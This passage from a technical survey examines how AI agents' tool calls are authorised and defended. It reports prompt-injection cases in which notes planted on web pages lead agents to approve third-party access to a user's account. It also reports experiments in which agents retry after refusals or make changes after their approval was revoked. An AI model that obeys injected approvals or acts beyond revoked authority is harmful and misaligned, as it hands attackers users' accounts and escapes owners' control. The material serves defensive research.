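When one party delegates a task to another, the recipient gets only the permissions both parties hold, and is bound by every prohibition on either. Suppose Dana may read invoices, read contracts and pay suppliers, and the accounts agent's role covers reading invoices, paying suppliers and editing supplier records. Acting for Dana, the agent may read invoices and pay suppliers. It then asks a helper agent, whose role covers reading invoices and contracts, to extract the figures from a bill. The helper may read only invoices. An attacker who takes over the helper can leak invoices but cannot pay anyone.

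Scopes also come with budgets, including a ceiling on the total damage that a session's actions could do. Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent can reach never grows from one handover to the next, because intersecting two sets cannot add anything to either. The remaining budget cannot grow either, because the ceiling can only fall and each agent inherits the amount already used. The proof needs that inheritance because a helper that started with a fresh budget might be able to do more damage than the agent that called it.

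OAuth, the usual standard for letting a program act on a user's behalf, does not do this by itself. One of its extensions can record that the helper acted for the accounts agent, which acted for Dana. But this record does not reduce anyone's permissions, and Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several handovers.

The protection depends on where the attacker gets in. If the accounts agent is compromised, the attacker can pay suppliers, and because Muruaga's system does not check the details of individual calls, it would allow a payment to the wrong supplier. To limit this, the person who starts a session can declare its task in advance. In tests that inserted the attacker's call directly instead of trying to trick a model into making it, this declaration cut successful manipulation attacks from 90.5% to 12.1% and destructive ones from 38.6% to 4.0%. The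 full system also reduced the share of tasks completed, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

### Stolen tokens and the MCP rules

An access token usually carries delegated authority. It is a string that a service accepts from whoever presents it. If someone copies one of Dana's signed messages and sends it again, the recipient can detect the copy because the nonce repeats. A stolen access token is harder to detect because its rightful holder also uses it repeatedly. The thief can do anything the token permits at the service it is for, until it expires or someone revokes it. If a token lasts an hour and allows payments of up to 2,000 euros to verified accounts, a thief making one payment a minute can send 120,000 euros without review.

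Many agents obtain and use tokens under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits. The version of 28 July 2026 makes authorisation optional. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) recommends a common set of rules for tools that agents reach over the web, and says that tools running on the user's own machine should instead take credentials from their local environment. Under the web rules, an authorisation server logs the user in and issues tokens to the client, the software that connects the agent to a tool.

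| Question | What the web rules require | What they leave to deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Which user | A token with every request; tools accept only tokens meant for them | How people log in |
| Which agent | An ID for each client, with credentials tied to the server that issued them | Whether each agent has its own ID, and whether the software is what it claims to be |
| Which session or task | Nothing, because the protocol no longer has sessions | Tying calls to a session or task |
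| Whose authority | Tools never pass a received token on to another service | How much a token permits and how long it lasts |

The rule against passing tokens on keeps services from mistaking one caller for another. A tool that needs a second service must obtain a separate token for it, so a token stolen from one service should not work at the other. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that requests made with a stolen token look legitimate, but it recommends short token lifetimes rather than requiring them.

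It also addresses a version of the confused deputy problem. Some MCP tools act as proxies, using a single identity with an outside service on behalf of all their clients. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how an attacker can exploit this. Dana approves the proxy once, and the outside service records her consent. Later, an attacker's client requests access through the same proxy. The service skips the consent screen because Dana has already approved the proxy, and the attacker gets access in her name. The rules therefore require such a proxy to ask Dana to approve each newly registered client.

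The July version removed sessions from the protocol, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). A tool that needs to keep information between calls now issues a handle, such as a payment batch ID, which the agent sends back as an ordinary argument. The security guidance forbids treating possession of a handle as proof of identity, and recommends storing each handle with the user ID from the verified token. If a payment tool skipped that step, anyone with the handle for Dana's batch could change the batch. Clients should also describe themselves in each request, though this is not required, and a gateway that relied on the description would be trusting an unverified claim.

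### Approvals the user never gave

A valid token or login shows whose authority the agent is using, but not whether the user wanted it used this way. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested this with agents in a browser already signed in as the user. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of a page about exporting billing data. An attacker had added a two-sentence note to the page that presented an access request as holding up the export. The agent followed a link to another site and approved a third party's access to the user's account. In a second scenario, the user asked the agent to finish pending setup tasks, and the page supplied an outside web address where the service would send the account's billing events.

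Hossen then added a gate at the service. Before the agent started, the service received a list of exactly what the task authorised, such as access to a named account by a named third party. It rejected any request not on the list. For a task that asked only for a summary, the list was empty.

| Condition | Runs in which the agent sent a request | Runs in which the action went through |
|---|---|---|
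| Attack, no defence | 73 of 73 | 73 |
| Attack, with gate | 70 of 70 | 0 |
| Task names the action, with gate | 73 of 73 | 73 |
| Same task as the attack, harmless page | 0 of 92 | 0 |
| Task names a different account, with gate (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| Task names a different account, with gate (GPT-5.5) | 0 of 8 | 0 |

The gate did not make the agents more careful. They sent 103 requests in the 70 gated attack runs, often trying again after a refusal. The controls in which the task named the action are important because a gate that refused everything would have scored just as well on the attacks. In the controls with a different account, a list that named only the third party would have let Claude Haiku 4.5 grant that party access to the wrong account, so the list has to name the account too.

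Hossen also told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorise an approval, but seven of ten attacks still succeeded. With the same instruction, only one in ten attacks succeeded on an earlier set of pages, which labelled the attacker's note as untrusted and used standard consent wording. Tests on clearly labelled pages can therefore make an instruction look much more protective than it is.

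The attack's 100% success rate comes from tests on two models, with one note per scenario. With an older model, GPT-5.4, the attack worked in four of ten runs, and a less direct note worked less often. The gate's perfect score depends on the list being correct, and the program that produced the lists recognised only two forms of task. A real service would also need a way to identify sessions controlled by an agent, and to receive the list through a channel that no web page could influence. Users would have to be more explicit, because the gate refuses a request to "complete any pending setup tasks" even when the address on the page is legitimate.

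The attack could also continue through the user. In 49 of 53 gated runs of the first scenario, the agent's final answer listed approving the access request as a next step. A user who followed this advice would approve the request themselves. Hossen recommends that the service report its refusals directly to the user.

### When the attacker has the user's account

All of these designs assume that Dana alone controls her login and keys. An attacker who has taken over her account passes every identity check, even if the gateway's authentication never fails open. Short-lived tokens don't help much, because the attacker can log in and get new ones. A list of what the task authorises doesn't help much either, because the attacker now writes the task.

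The remaining protection is the limit on Dana's own authority. Narrowing delegation ensures that no agent acting for her can do more than she can, so the damage depends on how much the company lets her do. The attacker can have the agent make payments below the review threshold, and each one will appear in the log as Dana's. Reviewing larger payments helps only if the attacker cannot also approve them from Dana's account. Requiring a passkey on a separate device is one way to prevent this. If the company becomes suspicious, it must contact her by another route, such as a phone number it recorded earlier, or it will repeat Doug and Mira's mistake.

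The most important question is whether Dana can also change the facts that the policy reads. If her role lets her mark supplier accounts as verified, the attacker can verify an account of their own and then pay it. If only a colleague can verify accounts, the attacker needs either a second compromised account or a way to corrupt the record of verified accounts.

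## When the policy reads false facts

A fraudulent payment can go through even if nobody has touched Dana's account, because the facts behind the decision may be wrong. Suppose invoice 4417 comes from a supplier whose account is marked "verified", although nobody at the company ever confirmed who owns it. Perhaps a clerk clicked the wrong button, or an import from an older system gave every account that status. The gateway looks up the account's status and allows the payment of 1,800 euros. It applies a sensible rule correctly, but the money still goes to the kind of account the rule should exclude.

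Suppose 10 of the company's 2,000 supplier records contain this error. If the company pays 400 invoices a month, spread evenly across its suppliers, about two payments will go to unconfirmed accounts, an error rate of 0.5%. That is a fair estimate for honest invoices, but not for forged ones, because an attacker can choose the supplier. If one of the ten accounts belongs to the attacker, every forged invoice will name it, and the gateway will allow every payment below the review threshold. Correcting the other nine records would reduce the average error rate to 0.05% but would not stop any of the fraudulent payments.

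Errors that block legitimate payments are easier to find than errors that permit bad ones. If a confirmed account has the status "unverified", the gateway denies a legitimate payment, the supplier complains and someone corrects the record. A payment that the gateway should have denied produces no such complaint. Companies therefore tend to correct the first kind of error and leave the second in the database, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how many of each remain.

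### Where the facts come from

An account's status is a business record, one of five kinds of fact that a gateway may need.

| Fact | Who supplies it | Who can change it | How the agent or injected text can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and source labels, such as "confidential" or "internal" | Data owners, administrators, automatic scanners | Anyone who can relabel a source | An attacker can add text to a source that already has a trusted label |
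| Declared tool effects | The tool's developer, or whoever wrote its adapter | The developer, with any update; the operator of a remote tool, at any time | Usually not at all, unless the agent can install or configure tools |
| The resource a name resolves to | Directories, lists of aliases, file systems | Administrators, and anyone who can add or rename an entry | The agent supplies the name, so it can pick the wrong entry |
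| Business records | Staff, online forms, imports from other systems | Anyone with permission to edit them | Directly if the agent can edit records, indirectly if it fills in forms |
| The user's intent | The user's request, which a model usually interprets | The user, or someone using the user's account | Injected text can mislead the model if the model reads outside material too |

The last column depends on how a company sets up its systems. If the accounts agent can both verify accounts and pay them, injected text can do the same damage as a thief with Dana's login. The account's status would still come from the company's own database but would no longer be independent of the agent.

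### Forged authorisation

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, measured what happens when injected text can set the facts that a check relies on. Their system, Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG), hides risky tools from the agent until it needs them and has authorisation. Each tool has a contract that lists its requirements, outputs, risk level and authorisation variables (facts that must hold before the agent can see the tool). For example, an email agent cannot see the tool for sending email until "recipient confirmed" is true. The software that runs the agent must also reject calls to hidden tools, or hiding them would achieve little.

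If *s* is the set of facts that currently hold and *α* is the set of a tool's authorisation variables, RACG shows a risky tool only when *α* ⊆ *s*. Its security therefore depends on who can add facts to *s*. Iyer and Babu divide all facts into a trusted set, *X*ₜ, and an untrusted set, and require that

*α*₁ ∪ *α*₂ ∪ … ∪ *α*ₙ ⊆ *X*ₜ

Every authorisation variable of every tool must be a trusted fact. Only a trusted step, such as user confirmation or a system check, may produce a trusted fact. A tool that copies or summarises outside content must never set one. This is the soundness condition, and the guarantee holds only if it is met.

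The test used 80 tasks in which a risky tool looked useful before the agent had authorisation to use it. Each task was run with three versions of an injected instruction, giving 240 trials. The agent was a script that obeyed the injected instruction whenever it could see the risky tool. No attack succeeded while the soundness condition held. When Iyer and Babu let the injected text also forge the authorisation variables, 25% of the attacks succeeded, the same share as with no authorisation check.

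The 25% comes from the benchmark's design. In 20 of the 80 tasks, the risky tool offered a shortcut to the user's goal. In the other 60, it was not the next step towards the goal when the injection arrived, so it stayed hidden anyway. An agent that needs its payment tool for almost every task would benefit much less from this second kind of protection.

The soundness condition also covers where a fact comes from, not what it means. In the benchmark, "deletion approved" becomes true for an email when the agent reads it. Iyer and Babu treat reading as a trusted step because the variable comes from verified metadata or the user's explicit action, never from the email's text. But a designer could still meet the condition with a variable whose name implies more than the trusted step establishes. For example, "verified" in a supplier database might mean that someone telephoned the supplier, or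 only that the account number has the right number of digits.

*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to grants. Each grant names its issuer and is invalid if that issuer comes from a web page or a tool's output. If an attacker's documentation describes an outside address as an "audit" endpoint, the agent may use that description when it reasons about the task, but the description cannot authorise it to send a report there. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, AIRGuard reduced successful attacks on one benchmark from 33 of 91 to 5. AIRGuard still has to determine which content led the agent to propose each call, and it can get that fact wrong too.

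### A trusted value in the wrong argument

A payment can go wrong even if every record is accurate. Suppose the company has two verified suppliers, Northgate Supplies and Northgate Services. Invoice 4417 comes from Northgate Supplies, but the agent enters the account number for Northgate Services. The number came from the company's own database, the account is verified and no attacker is involved, so the gateway allows the payment.

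Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, call such a value "trusted-but-unauthorized". In their example, a user asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager", and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. A provenance check, which asks where a value came from, accepts the address because the directory is a trusted source. Their system, IntentFlow, also checks whether the user authorised that particular value:

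1. A model turns the request into an intent contract, which lists the action and the recipients, file paths and web addresses that the user authorised. A directory compiled by hand translates phrases such as "my manager".
2. IntentFlow traces each argument of the proposed call to its source.
3. It looks up the argument's role. A recipient or a file path is "authority-bearing", because changing it can change whom or what the call reaches. The body of an email is not.
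4. It allows an authority-bearing value only if the value appears in the contract or in the user's own request, and its source is acceptable for that role.

In 50 test attacks, the wrong value came from trusted internal material. A check that looked only at provenance let all 50 through, while IntentFlow let none through. Results on other test sets were more mixed, especially for legitimate tasks.

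| Test set | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Main benchmark | 24 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Harder legitimate tasks | None included | 4 of 50 |
| Trusted values in the wrong argument | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Tasks adapted from AgentDojo | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Web addresses that are hard to resolve | 0 of 30 | 16 of 30 |

All 24 successful attacks changed text, such as an email's subject line, that went to an authorised destination. Ameur and colleagues leave such attacks out of scope, though a phishing message sent to an authorised recipient can still do harm.

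The five errors on the AgentDojo tasks came from false facts in IntentFlow's own hand-made registry. When the user referred to a database or service by name, the registry translated that name into a different address from the one the task needed. On the last test set, asking the user about uncertain cases raised completed tasks from 14 to 28 of 30, but this assumes that the user always answers correctly.

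A stricter check would use no directory and accept only values that appear word for word in the request. Ameur and colleagues tried a check of this kind, modelled on an earlier system called CaMeL. It also stopped all 50 attacks that used trusted values, but it rejected 16 of the 50 legitimate tasks because the user had referred to a person or service indirectly. The directory avoids these errors, but it is another component that the company must trust.

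IntentFlow can also fail if it misunderstands the request. In the controlled tests, the benchmark supplied the correct intent contract and the role of every argument, and in most tests it also flagged the injected documents. When a live model wrote the contracts for 400 tasks instead, no decision changed. Ameur and colleagues take this to mean the tasks were too easy to test how well the model understands requests. Roles are a clearer weakness. When IntentFlow had to infer the roles of 150 arguments from other developers' tools, it missed 25.9% of the authority-bearing arguments, which then skip the strict check.

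Two of the contracts supplied with the benchmark wrongly listed the attacker's address as authorised, and a simpler check that relied on the contract alone let both attacks through. IntentFlow blocked them because it had separately worked out the intended address from the request.

Another test showed that a label can be too coarse. In 40 attacks, a trusted document contained a block of outside text. The provenance check let all 40 through because the document's label covered everything in it. IntentFlow blocked all 40.

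### When a tool does more than it declares

A gateway can check only the effects it knows about. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, state the requirement precisely. Let Req(*a*) be the set of effects that the gateway has established as part of the requested action *a*, and let Eff(*S*, *a*) be the effects that actually occur when the action runs while the agent and its tools are in state *S*. The requirement is

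Eff(*S*, *a*) ⊆ Req(*a*)

so that nothing happens beyond what the gateway considered. If *P* is the set of effects that the policy permits, the gateway checks that Req(*a*) ⊆ *P*. Together, the two inclusions guarantee that Eff(*S*, *a*) ⊆ *P*, so every actual effect is a permitted one. Without the first inclusion, the gateway's check says nothing about the effects it left out.

For invoice 4417, Req(*a*) contains a single effect, a payment of 1,800 euros to the supplier's account. If a new version of the payment tool also sends a copy of each invoice to an outside analytics firm, Eff(*S*, *a*) contains two effects. The gateway approves the payment without checking the disclosure, even if the policy forbids sending invoices outside the company.

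Zhang and Zhang prove that a gateway can make this mistake any number of times while applying its rules correctly. In their construction, a coding agent is allowed to edit files and run tests on its own machine. The software around the agent then reloads its settings and adds a network service, but the gateway receives no notice of the change. Every later test run sends results out over the network, and the gateway allows it because the request is still for a local test. The same problem can arise without a settings change if a tool's code on the user's machine stays the same but the remote service it calls has changed.

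Tools often differ from their descriptions. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. They used a language model to compare each tool's description with its code. On 400 tools that people had also checked, the method found 192 of the 197 real mismatches, and 96% of the tools it flagged were real mismatches. In the full collection, it flagged 1,907 tools as inconsistent, and 35% of the servers had at least one.

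Not all of these mismatches are dangerous. About three quarters concerned the tool's main function, and the most common kind was a description that listed features the code lacked. The remaining 24.8%, or about 470 tools, had side effects that the description omitted, so Eff(*S*, *a*) goes beyond Req(*a*). One tool was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. A missing feature can be just as serious if it is a safeguard. According to its description, a tool for placing orders on a financial exchange required the user to confirm each order, but its code submitted orders directly. A company that relied on that description might decide its gateway didn't need to ask for approval.

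Shi and colleagues studied the descriptions that models read. A gateway may instead use separate declarations in an adapter, but anyone who writes those declarations from a false description will probably repeat its errors.

A tool may also be accurate when a company inspects it but change afterwards. Security researchers call a harmful change like this a "rug pull". *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to systems that use MCP, traces rug pulls to a gap in the protocol. MCP did not require cryptographic proof of a server's identity or of the integrity of its content, so a client recognised a server only by its web address or its location on the machine. The address or location can stay the same while the tool changes.

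### Taking facts from the system that owns them

The most direct remedy for forged facts is to look up each fact in the system responsible for it rather than rely on the agent's account. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) applies this rule to customer-service agents. A customer counts as eligible for a change only when a tool result confirms it, so a customer cannot get a refund by claiming to have a refundable ticket. PolicyGuide takes the customer's choices and consent from their messages, since nobody else can supply them. It uses a language model to judge whether the tool results confirm a fact. A gateway that relied on this judgement would bring a model back into the trusted computing base, so having ordinary code read the field directly is safer.

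Direct lookup prevents an injected sentence from being mistaken for a record, but it cannot detect an error in the record itself. All ten wrong supplier records would pass because they are in the right database. A second source, such as the bank's own information about who holds an account, could expose the error, unless both sources rely on the same form.

The equivalent remedy for names is canonical lookup, HCP's rule that the gateway itself works out which resource a call will touch. IntentFlow also follows web redirects and detects addresses that imitate others with similar-looking characters. Canonical lookup ensures that the gateway checks the resource the call will reach, but not that the user meant that resource. The gateway would therefore resolve Northgate Services correctly and still allow the wrong payment. To catch the mistake, it would have to compare the payee with the supplier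 on invoice 4417, and the invoice might be forged.

### Pinning tool definitions

A company can pin a tool by storing a hash of its definition when someone approves it and re-examining the tool whenever the hash changes. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, gives some idea of how much work this involves. The study tracked 19,099 servers in the official MCP registry over 89 days. Within 30 days, 3.3% of servers changed their short description and 11.9% changed some part of their entry, so a company using 50 typical servers could expect about six changed entries a month. Checking just the 5% of servers that had changed most often in the past caught only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. Bharti therefore recommends checking whenever the hash changes and periodically reviewing the whole registry.

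The registry entries are short summaries, not full tool definitions, and even a full definition can stay the same while the tool's behaviour changes. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent identical requests to 59 real tools over eleven weeks and found that seven changed their responses while their version numbers stayed the same. None of the changes looked malicious. Three weather tools had new content, a documentation tool began giving different recommendations, and three tools changed after a reinstallation because the installer had some choice of supporting library.

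ProbeID checks behaviour instead. When a company admits a tool, ProbeID records its responses to a set of test inputs, and later it repeats a secret, random selection of them. If a replacement tool behaves differently on a fraction *φ* of inputs, the chance that *m* random tests reveal it is

1 − (1 − *φ*)*ᵐ*

provided that the original tool always gives the same answer to the same input. For a replacement that differs on one input in twenty, 32 tests would reveal the change about 81% of the time.

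However, the tests can detect a changed tool only if they exercise the behaviour that changed. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced some of an agent's tools with altered copies, and the agent received at least one wrong value in 15 of 16 tasks. ProbeID reduced this to 9 of 16. The remaining errors came from two tools whose changes none of the recorded tests could detect, so repeating the tests would not have helped. The benchmark still scored every task as a success, which suggests that a company cannot rely on its agents' results to show that a tool has changed.

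ProbeID also compares only responses, so a payment tool that sent a copy of each invoice to an outsider would pass if its responses stayed the same. And a company can't safely test a live payment tool by making hundreds of payments, so it would have to use a test copy, which may not behave like the real one.

### Refusing when a fact is missing

IntentFlow's test with unclear web addresses shows the benefit of failing closed, which means refusing an action when a fact is missing. None of the 30 attacks succeeded when the system refused unresolved addresses, but five succeeded when it let them through. Both versions completed the same number of legitimate tasks.

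One setting of RACG never showed a risky tool without authorisation, but it blocked half of the tasks that legitimately needed one. The setting gave too little weight to risk, so the system kept choosing short, risky routes that its own authorisation check then refused.

Missing facts are also common. MCP lets developers attach annotations to a tool, including a hint about whether it is destructive. According to *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), a tool without annotations counts as destructive, and clients must not trust annotations from servers they don't trust. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, found that 58.8% of the tools in a random sample of 400 servers that run on the user's own machine lacked safety annotations. A gateway that refused every tool without them would block more than half of the tools in that sample, including many harmless ones.

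Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, found that annotations were widely used in a different population, 98,291 tools on remote servers. But the annotations were only coarse hints and could not fully describe, for example, how to undo an effect. Even with a complete and honest set of annotations, a gateway would lack some of the facts it needs.

Trofimov and Novikov also describe a fact that is easy to record wrongly. An agent pays an invoice, but the confirmation gets lost. If the system records the payment as failed, the agent may pay again. The correct status is "unknown", and the gateway should refuse a second payment until the bank establishes what happened to the first.

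Refusing calls with missing facts works only if the system can tell that a fact is missing. If a database fills every empty status field with "verified" by default, the gateway would find that status for the supplier on invoice 4417 and allow the payment.

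## Facts and approvals that expire before the action

A fact can be true when the gateway reads it and false by the time the call runs. Suppose invoice 4417 is for 2,400 euros, so the payment needs a reviewer. At ten o'clock the gateway finds that the supplier's account is verified. At half past ten the reviewer approves the payment, which joins a queue for the afternoon. At noon the supplier reports that a thief has taken over the account, and one of Dana's colleagues changes its status to "unverified". The earlier checks were correct when they were made, but the payment still goes out at two o'clock because nothing checks the account's status again.

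Security engineers call it a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw when a fact or approval can expire between the check and the action. Agents widen this gap because they plan, delegate and wait for people in between. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that makes an insurance payout based on a decision, even though the case file has changed since then.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) was the first dedicated study of flaws that let an agent act on a fact that has changed since it was checked. One of its remedies merges the check and the action that relies on it into a single tool, so the model cannot pause between them. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), combining this remedy with two others reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%. Merging tools cannot help when a person has to approve the action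 after the check.

### Seventeen fixed advisories

Igor Santos-Grueiro's *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* reviews 17 security advisories for the open-source agent OpenClaw and the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code. The vendors had fixed all 17 flaws. In each case, a user or operator had approved something, but the product then did something else, which had lasting effects.

In 12 of the 17 cases, nothing changed between the approval and the action, but the approval did not cover what ran. For example, OpenClaw accepted an approval for one machine as permission to run a command on another. In the other five cases, something changed after the approval was given, but the approval remained in effect.

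| Product | What someone approved | What changed before it ran | What the fix checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | An entry for an MCP server | The command in the entry | Whether the entry has changed, in which case Cursor asks again |
| OpenClaw | Running a script | The script's contents | Whether the script matches a snapshot from the time of approval |
| OpenClaw | A command | The program that the command's name led to | Whether the name still leads to the approved program |
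| OpenClaw | A working directory | The directory that a link pointed to | Whether the directory is a link |
| OpenClaw | A queued action | The operator's policy, which became stricter | Whether the current policy allows the action on delivery |

In the Cursor case, a collaborator could accept a harmless server entry in a shared project, and someone else with permission to edit the project could later replace the command in that entry. Cursor then ran the new command without asking for approval again. MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) includes a US government assessment from August 2025 that lists no known exploitation.

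The script case shows how hard it can be to find every fact that matters. OpenClaw's approval recorded the command but not the contents of the file that the command named. According to GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026), a first fix on 7 March 2026 took snapshots of shell scripts and a few other kinds of script. A review the next day found that scripts for two other runtimes were still not covered, and the complete fix followed on 9 March.

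GitLab's *GHSA-wj55-88gf-x564* (2026) describes queued actions that OpenClaw delivered without checking them against the current policy. OpenClaw now makes this check at delivery, but a smaller gap remains because the action runs slightly later on another machine, and the policy could change in between.

These cases do not show how often approvals fail. Thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw, and the review covers only flaws that someone found, published and fixed.

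### Commit-time authorisation

Each of these fixes checks one fact. Santos-Grueiro proposes a general rule called commit-time authorisation. Under this rule, at the moment an effect becomes permanent, at least one complete and current justification must permit exactly that effect. The component that makes the effect permanent is called the sink. For Dana's company, this is the service that sends payments to the bank.

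A justification *J* has five parts:

1. A live grant, *g*. Someone with authority has permitted this effect and has not withdrawn the permission.
2. Current premises, *P*. The outside facts behind the permission still hold, such as the account's verified status.
3. Finished dependencies, *O*. Any step that has to come first, such as a fraud check, is complete.
4. An exact binding, *b*. The payee, amount and operation are the ones that the grant covers.
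5. An eligible path, *e*. Nobody has cancelled or replaced the task that is making the call.

If *σ* is the state of all the relevant records at that moment and *c* is the exact effect, the validity condition is

Valid(*σ*, *c*, *J*) = Shape(*J*) ∧ Trusted(*J*) ∧ Coherent(*J*) ∧ Live(*g*, *c*) ∧ Current(*P*) ∧ Ready(*O*) ∧ Bound(*b*, *c*) ∧ Eligible(*e*)

Live, Current, Ready, Bound and Eligible restate the list. Shape means that *J* contains every part the policy requires. A policy may choose not to require premises, dependencies or the path, but it must always require the grant and the binding. Trusted means that the service responsible for each part has signed it. Coherent means that all the parts belong to the same justification.

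The sink may apply *c* if any available justification is valid. For example, the payment can go ahead if one manager withdraws approval but another manager's approval still stands.

CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's implementation, collects the signed parts and selects a valid justification. The sink then checks again in the same indivisible operation that applies the effect, because a revocation could otherwise arrive between CommitGate's selection and the payment.

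Ordinary approval systems tie an approval to only some of the things it depends on. *Guarded Commits* (2026) notes that GitHub's protection for code merges ties an approval to the proposed change, but not to the evidence the reviewer saw or to the policy version.

### Pooled evidence

The Coherent condition prevents a failure that can happen even when every piece of evidence is genuine. Suppose a support agent wants to close ticket 42. A manager gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. The customer then adds a complaint, which moves the ticket to version 8. A second manager reads the complaint, gives approval 4 and then revokes it, but nobody revokes approval 3.

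| Evidence offered | Is the grant live? | Is the version it names current? | Separate checks | Whole-justification check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from approval 3 | Yes | No, version 7 | Refuse | Refuse |
| All from approval 4 | No | Yes, version 8 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Grant from approval 3, version from approval 4 | Yes | Yes | Accept | Refuse |

The mixture in the last row passes separate checks for a live grant and a current version, even though no manager with a live approval has agreed to close the ticket with the complaint in it.

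Separate checks let different justifications supply different parts, as long as every part is supplied (∀ part ∃ *J*), whereas commit-time authorisation requires a single justification that supplies every part (∃ *J* ∀ part). To enforce this, each service signs its claim together with the identifier of the justification it belongs to. CommitGate refuses the mixture because it contains two identifiers.

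When Santos-Grueiro built such a mixture and removed the identifier check, the change to the ticket went through. Pooling has appeared only in constructed cases like this one, and none of the 17 advisories describes it.

### Whether agents notice the change

Santos-Grueiro tested whether an agent would stop if it knew its approval had lapsed. He gave five models 18 tasks, each ending in a lasting change on a local service. The instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions. The agent got no signal, got a factual notice, or had a tool to check the current status.

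The table gives the number of runs, out of 36, in which the model completed the task through an unauthorised change.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's service refused many of its requests under a cybersecurity category that also catches harmless work.

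Some failures in the first column were unavoidable because the agent could not find out that an approval had been withdrawn. But in 14 of the 36 runs, the agent's ordinary tools could have revealed the change, and four of the models still made between 8 and 13 unauthorised changes. Failures were much less common with notices. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice happened because it sent the final change together with the preparation step, before any notice could arrive.

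The status tool helped only models that used it. GPT queried it after the change in 34 of 36 runs and Sonnet in 12. A model can still lose its authority just after its last query, so querying reduces the risk of acting on expired authority but doesn't eliminate it.

There were no unauthorised changes with a protected sink, as expected, since the sink and the scoring apply the same rule. Task completion is more informative. Each model had 42 protected runs in which the agent could still have finished the work legitimately, for example by renewing a fact. Depending on the model, the agent did so in 9 to 30 of those runs.

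Ordinary benchmarks do not detect the problem. On three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, Santos-Grueiro revoked the agent's authority just before its first change. Without protection, four of the models made the change anyway in all 12 of their runs, and the official scorer gave every run full marks because it checks only the final database.

### Publishing code after a revocation

The tasks using OpenHands, a toolkit for software agents, were longer. Each agent had to fix a bug, run tests and publish the result to production. The release instructions named a status command and told the agent to publish to a separately approved staging area if it lost approval for production.

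GPT, Fable and Sonnet produced code that passed the tests in every run. When the publishing service checked only the state of the code repository, all 12 of their runs with a revoked approval published to production. When the service also checked the approval as it published, no run with a revoked approval published to production, and all 12 runs with a valid approval succeeded. With this check in place, after a silent revocation, the models published to staging in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. No model queried the approval's status before first trying to publish to production.

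An agent can therefore still finish a task after a refusal if it knows of another authorised route. The experiment does not show that agents can find such a route for themselves. Qwen and Gemma rarely finished the task even with a valid approval, so their results provide little evidence about revocation.

### When the model gets no turn

LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, has an approval feature that pauses a call, waits for a decision, and then runs the approved call without rechecking the approval policy or the outside records. Even a careful model can't catch facts or approvals that have expired by then, because it has no turn between the decision and the action.

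Santos-Grueiro changed the approval or the ticket during this pause in 23 runs across the five models. Without CommitGate's adapter, LangChain applied all 28 of the resulting writes (changes to tickets), although none was still authorised. With the adapter, the system refused all 28. In the wider set of runs with the adapter, it applied all 62 writes that had a current, exact approval and refused the other 69.

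One failure happened without outside interference. Each model grouped two writes into one message when the ticket was at version 7, and a reviewer approved both. The first write moved the ticket to version 8, so the approval for the second was out of date. LangChain ran the second write, but the protected version refused it.

Rechecking shortly before the write is not enough either. In a test with separate approval and ticket services, the recheck caught approvals that had already lapsed but missed those revoked just afterwards. Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, found the same pattern with a different design. A check at the proposal stage alone let through all 4,403 actions that later became invalid. A final check of both the action and its authority stopped all of them and allowed all 5,899 valid actions.

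A final check protects only the facts that its designers included. Shu's design did less well on an outside test suite, where 25% of attacks succeeded because they exploited facts it did not represent. A reimplementation that Shu calls "CommitGuard-faithful" let through 44.5%. Santos-Grueiro reads this as a test of commit-time authorisation and objects that it used a different policy and sink.

The extra check takes little time. CommitGate added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the typical permission decision, and less than 1 millisecond on average to a complete path of 47 to 57 milliseconds. These figures are the time CommitGate's general method adds over a simpler program that applies the same policy, so they don't include the basic time needed to check permission.

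### Revocation takes time to arrive

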